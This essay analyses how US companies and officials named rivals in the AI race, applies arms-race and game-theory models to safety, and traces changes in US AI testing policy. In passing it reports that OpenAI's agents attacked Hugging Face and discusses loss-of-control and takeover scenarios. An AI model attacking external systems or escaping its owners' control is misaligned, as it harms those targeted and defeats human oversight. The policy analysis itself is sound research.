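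The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 is much larger, but warnings about China explain only part of the increase. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", a category much wider than AI. The request also includes $4.2 billion for the military's own AI infrastructure, which had received nothing in the two previous years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. DefenseScoop reported that Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, justified the spending on drones by saying that they were "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield". Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) connects the request to weapons that American forces had used in the war with Iran.

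OpenAI's advice on the AI Action Plan is better evidence of self-interest because its requests were so varied. The company asked for faster construction of data centres and more government use of AI, among other things, to ensure that American AI would prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). Faster construction would plausibly affect the contest with China, but more government use would mainly bring OpenAI customers.

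Campaign money followed in August 2025, when Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money directly to candidates). It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favoured AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs, one for AI policy in California and one for candidates in state elections. States don't control chip exports or the armed forces, so in state campaigns China serves mostly as a reason not to pass state laws.

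### What money does not explain

Nvidia and Anthropic both say that America should win, but they disagree about how. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". It also had a financial reason to oppose the controls. When Washington began to require licences for the H20 chip, Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Anthropic has supported tighter controls. Amodei wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic had also given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to China's Communist Party.

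Anthropic still stands to gain from chip controls, which slow down DeepSeek and other Chinese competitors. But a company that cared only about the next year's sales would have kept the customers Anthropic gave up. The NonZero Newsletter calls Amodei's hostility to China more ideological and less opportunistic than Altman's. That is one observer's opinion, though the lost revenue supports it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's motives are harder to judge. Soon after writing *Situational Awareness*, he started a hedge fund of the same name, which invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He profits if people believe his forecast of an enormous build-out. But he would also have wanted to make these investments if he believed the forecast himself, so the fund is poor evidence of whether he is sincere.

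Biden's senior officials are the best evidence of sincere belief. In January 2025, days before the officials left office, two Axios reporters wrote that they worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but were "unusually blunt in private" that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. The passage is quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. These officials had no contract to win or rule to avoid, though officials may use private briefings to improve their reputations.

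### Which explanation fits which change?

OpenAI's founders most likely named Google as their rival in 2015 because they believed it was one. They did so in private emails, before they had a product to sell or a law to oppose, and Google really was ahead. They named no rival in public, perhaps because they were hiring researchers who had friends and former colleagues at Google.

The turn to China in 2017 and 2018 had mixed causes. The State Council's plan was real and public, and people with something to sell reacted to it quickly. According to Transformer, a sponsored article in The Atlantic by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest as important as the space race. When senators were considering privacy rules, Mark Zuckerberg warned them about Chinese companies. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to charm the Chinese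 government, so his interests had changed at least as much as China had. There is still no evidence for Altman's claim that China had a secret AGI project, and his need for billions of dollars explains the claim better than anything known about China.

Belief played a larger part in the chip controls of October 2022. Paul Triolo recalls in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the early focus, in 2021 and 2022, was on preventing the misuse of advanced AI in general. The focus then narrowed to China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or gain some advantage by reaching AGI first. China was also the only country close enough to the United States in AI to be a plausible rival. The Council on Foreign Relations counts forty notable AI models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe.

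Around Trump's return to office, the named rival changed mainly because of the audience. Andreessen said that when he raised China in Washington, policymakers went from favouring AI regulation to wanting American companies to beat the Chinese, according to Responsible Statecraft. *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China* (Pringle, 2024) reported Altman's support within a month of the election. Days before the inauguration, Altman told Trump in a 25-minute phone call that the industry would reach AGI during Trump's presidency. The Japan Times (2025) describes this as an appeal to Trump's love of a big story and a big deal. Altman may have believed the forecast, but he was also preparing an announcement that would put OpenAI at the centre of the new administration's AI plans.

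Trump's officials went on to loosen the chip controls even though DeepSeek had just shown that China was closer than many Americans thought, which was a reason to tighten them. A changed threat therefore can't explain the decision, and commercial interest is a better explanation. Babic and Wong (2026) report that on 9 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25 percent fee on all sales, and that critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of "selling out" national security. But officials who didn't expect AGI soon had an honest reason to prefer sales to restrictions. The rule of November 2026 looks more like a response to new facts, because it went against Nvidia's interest and followed a scandal over chips that may have reached China through Singapore.

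Self-interest fits best as an explanation for the attacks on domestic critics as China's helpers. The attacks came while legislators were considering particular laws, such as SB 1047 in California, and companies that would have been subject to those laws paid for many of the attacks.

None of the four explanations fits the treatment of Anthropic in early 2026 very well. The speakers were the president and the defence secretary, who had no product to sell, and Anthropic had not suddenly become more dangerous. Interest, in a broad sense, comes closest, because the Pentagon was trying to force the company to accept a contract term it had refused.

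When executives began to name AI itself as the danger in 2026, they had new evidence. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and AI was improving faster than before. In early September Altman told Axios that OpenAI was "very proudly on team humanity" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). He didn't want to rest the case on the attack alone, so he also pointed to the models' rapid progress. He made much the same point to G20 technology ministers, telling them that "people should run the future, not AI" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

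A call to defeat China would have sounded odd to the foreign ministers, but they can't be the only reason Altman didn't make one, because he gave American reporters the same message. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, speaking at the same meeting, warned against frightening people about AI and told the ministers that the worst outcome was to be "left behind". Huang wanted to sell chips to as many of their countries as possible, and he could warn them about being left behind without naming a rival.

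## What do theories of races predict when a rival is named?

Naming a rival may change how both sides behave, whatever the speaker's reasons. Scholars have modelled military build-ups since the 1930s, and in the past decade or so they have adapted these models to AI. Most of the models include a factor that hostile talk could plausibly increase, such as ill will, alarm or fear that the other side will win. The models differ on whether a country does better to reassure its rival or to outrun it.

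### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote the best-known model of an arms race. Two countries have armaments x and y, which change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The left side of the first equation is the speed at which the first country arms. The term ay is its reaction to the other country's weapons, so a larger a means more alarm at each weapon. The term mx is the cost burden, which grows with the weapons the country already has. The last term, g, is grievance, the ill will that would make it arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The second equation has the same parts for the second country.

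The build-up stops when both speeds are zero, so that mx = ay + g and ny = bx + h. The second condition gives y = (bx + h)/n. Putting this into the first gives mnx = abx + ah + ng, and therefore

x* = (ng + ah)/(mn − ab).

This level is stable only if mn is greater than ab, that is, if cost restrains the two countries more than they alarm each other.

If the countries are identical, with m, n, g and h all equal to 1, each settles at a level of 2 when a and b are 0.5, 5 when they are 0.8, and 10 when they are 0.9. When a and b are 1 or more, there is no stable level, and both countries keep arming without limit. A small increase in alarm therefore raises the level most when both countries are already very alarmed.

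Hostile rhetoric could affect three of these terms. A speech about the other country's crimes may raise the grievance term, g. Presenting each of its new weapons as a threat may raise a, and insisting that no expense is too great may lower m. An increase in g is the least dangerous of the three changes, because doubling g on both sides only doubles the final level and never makes the race escalate without limit.

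Talk in one country also affects the other. If a and b are 0.5 and only the first country's grievance doubles, its armaments rise from 2 to about 3.3. The second country's rise from 2 to about 2.7, although its own grievance has not changed. But if the second country doesn't react (b is zero), its armaments stay at 1, and the first country's stop at 1 + a, however strongly it reacts. A runaway race requires both countries to react to each other, so it matters whether Beijing is responding to Washington or carrying out its own plans.

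Richardson tested the equations on the rival European alliances before 1914. The yearly increases in their combined defence budgets fell close to the straight line he expected, but he had only four of them. Later researchers who tried to fit the equations to American and Soviet budgets often found that each country's spending followed its own previous budget more closely than the other side's. Richardson also said that the equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Governments sometimes do, as when the naval powers agreed in 1922 to limit their battleships.

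The cost term, m, is the least convincing when applied to AI. Unlike warships, AI models bring in revenue and attract investors, which could make m very small or even negative. Spending could then rise fast without any hostility, so a steep rise in AI investment is poor evidence that countries are provoking each other.

### Enmity and the length of the lead

In Richardson's model, weapons are dangerous only to the other side. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race to build something that might harm everyone. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c (its skill at building AI) and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and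 causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind which team wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning is then worth just under s − Δ to it, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team will therefore undercut the leader only if

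s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can thus raise its safety to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1, without tempting the second team to overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without the algebra.

The safest level the leader can hold is its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, that level is 0.5. The second team's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it lets the leader win (0.5 × 0.6) or overtakes it (0.5 − 0.2), so it has no reason to try to overtake the leader. At an enmity of 1, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent although nobody's skill has changed. Less safe outcomes can also be stable, because a leader that has cut its precautions may lose if it alone restores them.

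In the formula, halving enmity has exactly the same effect as doubling the lead, so it supports both sides of the argument about China. Katja Grace, who compared AI to a crowd on thin ice, could cite it as a reason to reduce enmity. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted an American lead partly as a safety margin, could cite it as a reason to lengthen that lead.

One policy can change both the lead and enmity. If export controls lengthened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.33. A policy improves safety only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China.

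Every team in the model has the same enmity, but only the second team's enmity appears in the derivation. If the United States is ahead, the harm from enmity in this version of the model depends on how much Chinese developers or officials fear an American victory. American hostility to China does no direct harm, but American speeches can add to that fear, especially when they describe what the winner will do to the loser. *The Manhattan Trap* gives Dario Amodei's call for "robust military superiority" as an example of language that would give China and Russia clear reason to worry.

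High enmity can also be an honest judgement about a terrible regime. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. In the model, the slogan corresponds to an enmity above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

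A company can lower its rivals' enmity by promising them a share of the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise that the winner will share extremely large profits. Amodei suggested a similar offer for governments, which would share the benefits of AI with countries that stopped competing. Such offers work only if the other side believes that the winner will keep its word once nobody can force it to.

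### More teams, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when there are more teams, and when teams know more about each other. The table applies their formulas when capability varies at random between 0 and 2, so differences in capability can be up to twice as large as what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
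|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer together. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Adding teams can then make the race safer, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

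A more surprising result is that information about capabilities can lead teams to take more risks. A team that doesn't know its own capability or anyone else's can't tell whether cutting its precautions would make it the winner. Once all the teams know that two of them are close in capability, those two have a reason to take risks. Accurate reports about who is ahead, including measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models, could therefore do harm.

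A newer model suggests the opposite. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), as summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), study two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. If the risk is low, they can go on racing forever, and if it is high, neither will race. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back.

The two models give different results largely because of timing. In the older one, teams choose their safety level once, so they can use information about each other only to judge whom they could beat. In the newer one, firms keep watching each other, so they can also use it to check that a competitor is still holding back. This is closer to the situation of the frontier labs, which make such choices repeatedly. However, the labs often keep their best AI models private, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) represents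 by letting rivals see a new capability only after a delay.

All these models simplify in ways that affect their predictions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, every precaution slows development, but some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. The model also assumes a single winner, whereas AI methods have so far spread within months. AI products also have few network effects, according to an article in Lawfare, so they don't become much more useful to each customer as others join. A company that comes second can therefore still do well, which should lower enmity between companies.

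The teams are also assumed to know how dangerous their AI is. A team that wrongly thinks its AI is harmless will cut precautions however friendly it feels towards the others, so reducing enmity won't help. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that its own model is also limited, because it has two identical players and fixes in advance how fast they learn to make AI safe. It calls the two-player assumption consistent with a race between the United States and China. But this comparison assumes that both governments want the same prize, and it leaves out competition between American companies.

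### When does a build-up provoke a rival?

In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two ways of thinking about a hostile country. In the spiral model, both countries mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's defences for preparations to attack. Threats make the hostility worse, and reassurance helps. In the deterrence model, one country wants to expand, and reassurance encourages it. The usual examples are the approach to the First World War for a spiral and the appeasement of Hitler for failed deterrence. The right policy depends on what the rival wants, which is hard to judge because a country planning to attack has reason to look harmless.

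In his 1978 work on the security dilemma, Jervis added that fear is strongest when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. If defence is easier and the two kinds of weapon are easy to tell apart, a country can protect itself without frightening its neighbours.

Charles Glaser used similar conditions to ask when an arms race is a sensible choice. He thought many arms races had wasted money, damaged relations and made war more likely. But even a country that wants only security may have good reason to build up its arms when attack has the advantage, when it is declining and faces a rising adversary, or when new technology makes the weapons in which it led obsolete.

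People who name China as the rival have a respectable theoretical argument. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, attack would have an overwhelming advantage over defense, and existing arsenals would lose much of their value. Glaser's first and third conditions would then both hold. But China would also have a reason to race, or to attack before the United States built superintelligence.

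If AI brings smaller military gains, the argument is less clear. AI that finds weaknesses in software helps attackers break in and defenders fix the flaws. It is also hard to tell whether a data centre serves civilians or an army, which can produce a security dilemma even without hostile speeches.

Speakers who say that China must not win usually assume the deterrence model. They may be right about Taiwan, which Beijing openly says it intends to bring under its control. But that aim is weak evidence that Chinese leaders want superintelligence in order to rule the world, because a government can be expansionist on one issue and mainly worried about its own safety on another.

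### Do arms races lead to war?

A 1979 study by Michael Wallace, who proposed the strict definition of an arms race, covered 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

Critics replied that Wallace had counted the world wars once for each pair of countries that fought. Paul Diehl repeated the analysis in 1983 with a different measure of build-ups and fewer duplicates. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and most of the wars broke out without such a build-up.

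In 1997 Susan Sample traced much of the disagreement to how the two men had measured build-ups and chosen their cases. She found that build-ups did make disputes more likely to escalate, but much less so after 1945, possibly because of nuclear weapons. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), whom *The Manhattan Trap* cites on this point, looked for arms races between long-standing rivals whether or not a dispute had broken out. They also found that arms races were followed by more conflict.

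None of this shows whether arming causes war, since countries also arm because they expect to fight. For the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, the period since 1945 is the better guide, and it is fairly reassuring. It would be much less reassuring if AI made it possible to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they were launched.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman begin *The Manhattan Trap* by granting two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that anyone who accepts both should want to avoid the race.

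If China knew that an American project would soon put it at America's mercy, it might attack data centres or chip factories before that happened, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways. China might not understand the stakes, but then it wouldn't be racing. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the buildings and electricity it would need. Or China might think it could win, but only if the race were so close that it left no time for safety.

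Espionage creates a similar dilemma for the United States. Its lead disappears if Chinese spies can copy the American system, but China has more reason to use force if they can't.

A decisive advantage also makes it more dangerous to lose control of AI, because a system that could defeat every army could also defeat its owner's army. The system would probably have to improve extremely fast to get so far ahead of other countries' systems, which would leave little time to develop new ways of controlling it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of their own country, which might end the democracy that advocates of racing want to save from China.

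The paper concludes that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. The table shows the paper's illustrative payoffs, with the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p to the United States, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The United States should hold back if p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Because this threshold is low, Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work with imperfect inspections.

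Their conclusion depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If a country that raced alone could expect to control its AI, avoid war and dominate everyone else, racing alone might be worth 12. The United States would then do better to race whatever China did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner would presumably choose a number well above 2.

*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and considers that outcome just as bad. A government that cares above all about its own survival will go ahead, even at some risk to humanity. If it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent, it would hold back. The decision depends on what officials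 believe about Chinese intentions, and confident claims that China is racing can raise their estimate without adding any evidence.

Other researchers agree that a race isn't inevitable. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which the loser's payoff depends on how large an advantage the winner gains. In their model, a moratorium serves each country's own interest under some conditions. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a post about this work published by KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, they say that whether those conditions hold today is a separate question.

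Checking an agreement may be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They point out that arms control works best when inspectors can distinguish military from civilian technology, and when the technology is not widely used across the economy. Otherwise inspections either miss too much or reveal other secrets. They expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. But the American companies closest to building a superintelligence also train their models in commercial data centres and sell them to millions of customers. An inspector who knew where the largest data centre was might still not know whether the next model trained there would be an ordinary product or a superintelligence.

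### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues assess the dangers of a race without assuming that governments are well informed. The first danger is defeat, since at most one country can win and it may not be the one that started the race. A country that persuades a slower rival to speed up makes its own defeat more likely.

The second danger is war, though they are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a country would attack to stop a rival's project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over data centres that look harmless. A burst of progress could change their minds, and so could a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

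War could also start by mistake. Because AI is hard to measure, both sides might expect to win. Armies that fall behind might let machines make decisions about nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

The third danger, loss of control, is the only one that earlier arms races lacked. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to take time and money away from safety research, make the two countries less willing to work on safety together, and encourage secrecy. If many groups are trying to build superintelligence and disagree about what is safe, the least cautious of them may decide the outcome.

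Rivals still have an interest in common, because neither wants the other to lose control of its AI. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country that discovered a reliable way to control AI would have a similar reason to share it. If the method didn't slow anyone down, sharing it would improve safety even between bitter enemies.

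### Can talk do harm without a race?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that the language of a race is itself risky because it can weaken precautions and make conflict more likely. Hagendorff took up the point in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), writing that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely even if it is a "mere narrative". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* denies that there was an arms race in 2021, but warns that armed forces that believed in one might skimp on testing. A team chooses its precautions based on the competition it thinks it faces, so it could weaken them even if no competitor existed.

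The trust dilemma shows how talk might also create a real race. Suppose American officials think there is a 20 percent chance that China will hold back. With the payoffs above, they should hold back too. If a year of speeches lowers their estimate to 10 percent, they should race, even though nothing in China has changed. Chinese officials who notice this will lower their own estimate that America will hold back, and will start racing as well. Both governments will then have been right to expect a race, but they will be worse off than if both had held back.

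A June 2026 collection of essays from Cambridge University makes the same prediction. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think the framing's accuracy matters less than its power to make itself come true. The Bennett School (2026) lists the military historian Lawrence Freedman and the economist Diane Coyle among the contributors.

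The AI Impacts blog distinguishes between people who are racing and incentives that make racing worthwhile. If people are racing only because they misunderstand their incentives, a better argument could persuade them to stop. If the incentives do reward speed, changing the language won't be enough, and someone has to change the payoffs, for example through inspections or a promise to share the benefits.

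There are also reasons to doubt that speeches have so much influence. Chinese officials can watch what the United States does, and they probably learn more from export controls than from a senator's remark about winning. American policy has not consistently matched the rhetoric, which gives them some reason to discount the speeches. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government set on winning at any cost would hardly have kept loosening its controls on powerful chips. Someone who stays silent about a real threat may also leave the country unprepared, as British politicians did when they played down German rearmament in the 1930s.

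## What did naming a rival do to safety work?

Models of AI races predict that a developer who badly fears losing will take fewer precautions. This is hard to check because nobody can observe how the same lab or government would have acted without a rival. OpenAI might have rushed its safety tests anyway to please customers, and Donald Trump might dislike AI rules just as much if China had no AI industry.

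The reasons people give are some evidence, but people may mention China because it persuades others. Timing can rule out an explanation, since an event can't cause a decision made before it. Comparisons are more useful, for example between versions of the same order that officials wrote before and after somebody warned them about China, or between two companies that faced the same competitors and behaved differently.

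### California's testing bill

Opponents of California's SB 1047 used China in different ways. In August 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was the worst time to put new burdens on American ones. It also warned that developers might leave for other states or countries, including China. Later that month, OpenAI (2024) used China to argue for federal instead of state regulation, telling Wiener that a clear set of federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China". Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) records that the bill's industry critics expected it to harm American competitiveness.

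Neither letter has much about China. Andreessen Horowitz wrote mostly about costs and legal risk. The bill targeted models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the firm objected that several start-ups it had funded had raised more than that for training. Developers would have had to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. The state could have fined them 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The firm had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, so it would probably have opposed these rules whatever Chinese companies were doing.

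OpenAI sent Governor Gavin Newsom a copy of its letter, so the China argument was available to him. Newsom (2024) does not mention China in his veto message, and the only race he mentions is the "race to regulate" a young technology. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that California did have a role in regulating AI's risks to national security. He worried about holding back innovation, and he pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in his state. He may have left out a reason that influenced him, but his decision to sign SB 53 a year later suggests that he cared more about the burden on companies than about the rival. SB 53 is a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and he signed it when talk of China had grown much louder after DeepSeek's release.

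### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The Republican Party promised to repeal the order in its platform of July 2024, because it thought the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. That passage does not mention China. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and David Sacks cited DeepSeek's R1 to defend a decision that the party had already made for other reasons.

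In June 2025 the administration turned the US AI Safety Institute, which Biden's officials had created to test frontier models, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Explaining the change in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Again, China was not the stated reason for removing "safety" from the name.

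China does affect the centre's work, though. CAISI was to compare American AI with that of "adversaries" and look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in the adversaries' systems. It was also to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments and make sure the United States dominated international standards. It was still to test American models under voluntary agreements, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That wording could exclude dangers nobody had yet demonstrated, which in 2025 arguably included AI escaping human control.

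The centre's remit has hardly changed since, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. The page's title is the centre's newest name, and it lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The rivalry thus gave the government a reason to keep paying for tests, some of them very good, such as the CAISI study that put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind.

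But the centre lost influence during 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports of that halt. The next head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In October the White House was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information.

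Fear of China explains little of this, since a government that feared Chinese AI would want a strong office for testing it. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. If so, treating Anthropic, an American company, as a rival did the centre more harm than treating China as one.

CAISI is also small, with about $15 million in funding this year. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. In Washington, the race has been much more effective as an argument for building AI than for testing it. The Pentagon has asked for $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure in 2027, about 280 times CAISI's funding.

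### The campaign against state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of Trump's budget bill. Supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without the ban, as the law professor Gilad Abiri recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Many of those senators wanted to beat China but didn't accept that this required stopping their own states from regulating AI.

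That December, Trump revived the idea with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have combined limits on state laws with $100 million for CAISI. Transformer reports that most Democrats thought the limits too broad, which left the bill almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

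The 2025 ban on state AI laws went further than OpenAI's argument for federal regulation, because it would have removed those laws without replacing them with federal safety rules.

### Twelve days in May

The best before-and-after comparison comes from an executive order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026. He called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft of the order. Under the draft, developers could choose to give the government and selected partners access to a powerful new model 90 days before release, so that they could find and fix weaknesses. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. The draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

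Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, had phoned him that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's fears that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American companies and let China take the lead. Another source said that Trump "just hates regulation".

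Trump signed an order on 2 June. According to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, it was almost identical to the earlier version, except that it cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico, which called the cut the industry's "latest victory".

So the government probably lost 60 days of early access to each model because of a phone call in which Sacks mentioned China. The comparison doesn't show how much of this loss was due to China, because Sacks also raised the fear of licensing. There were also practical objections to 90 days. Companies had recently released six models within three months, and Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had enough people to review so many at once.

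People who shared Trump's wish to stay ahead of China disagreed with him about the order. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly wanted it signed. Days before the ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had gone further by asking for compulsory tests.

The government still restricted companies' models under the weaker review. By July the administration had put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer describes the decision on Anthropic's models as the outcome of a struggle between officials and business leaders who had influence with the president, in which CAISI's tests mattered little. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that, without settled rules, the government would deal with each model through back channels. These interventions show that the administration was willing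 to hold back leading American models even while it talked of winning the AI race.

### Is a lead worth the rules?

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety rules to get ahead. The belief makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, rules slow companies down a good deal, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false.

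Abiri argues that leads don't last, and cites figures in which the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The lead was still short in 2026 when measured in months. Abiri concludes that it is foolish to give up lasting protection for a temporary gain.

Opponents of regulation can draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. If the lead is six months, a 90-day delay would use up half of it and a 30-day delay a sixth. But a review before release would reduce the lead by less than that, because a company can train its next model while officials test the finished one. OpenAI kept its long lead with GPT-4 despite waiting months to release it. A rule that stopped training would reduce the lead much more.

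Abiri's case that rules don't slow companies is weaker. It relies largely on research into environmental regulation, including a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small. Small effects don't show that rules help companies, and power stations, unlike AI companies, don't face new rivals every few weeks. Frazier and Rozenshtein support the government's review but accept that a lab taking part would ship later than one that stayed out. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out in 2024 that Apple and Meta were already withholding AI products from the European Union. This shows that companies respond to rules, but Apple and Meta were delaying sales in one market, not necessarily their research.

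The argument about overall security is the most persuasive. Abiri fears that unregulated models will soon give hostile governments better tools for cyberattacks and disinformation, and will later help small groups make biological weapons. In the long run, racing companies may build AGI that nobody can control. Being ahead of China doesn't protect Americans from a terrorist who uses an American model. But Abiri would have to show that a given rule reduces these dangers enough to outweigh its drawbacks, and the answer will differ between, say, a 30-day review and a ban on releasing model weights.

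Sacks had complained that Biden's order hampered American companies without regard to "whether China would do the same". China was already stricter in one respect, because since 2023 its companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with regulators before offering many chatbots to the public. Those rules are largely about political content, so they don't prove that China is concerned about catastrophic risks, but they did not stop Chinese developers from catching up.

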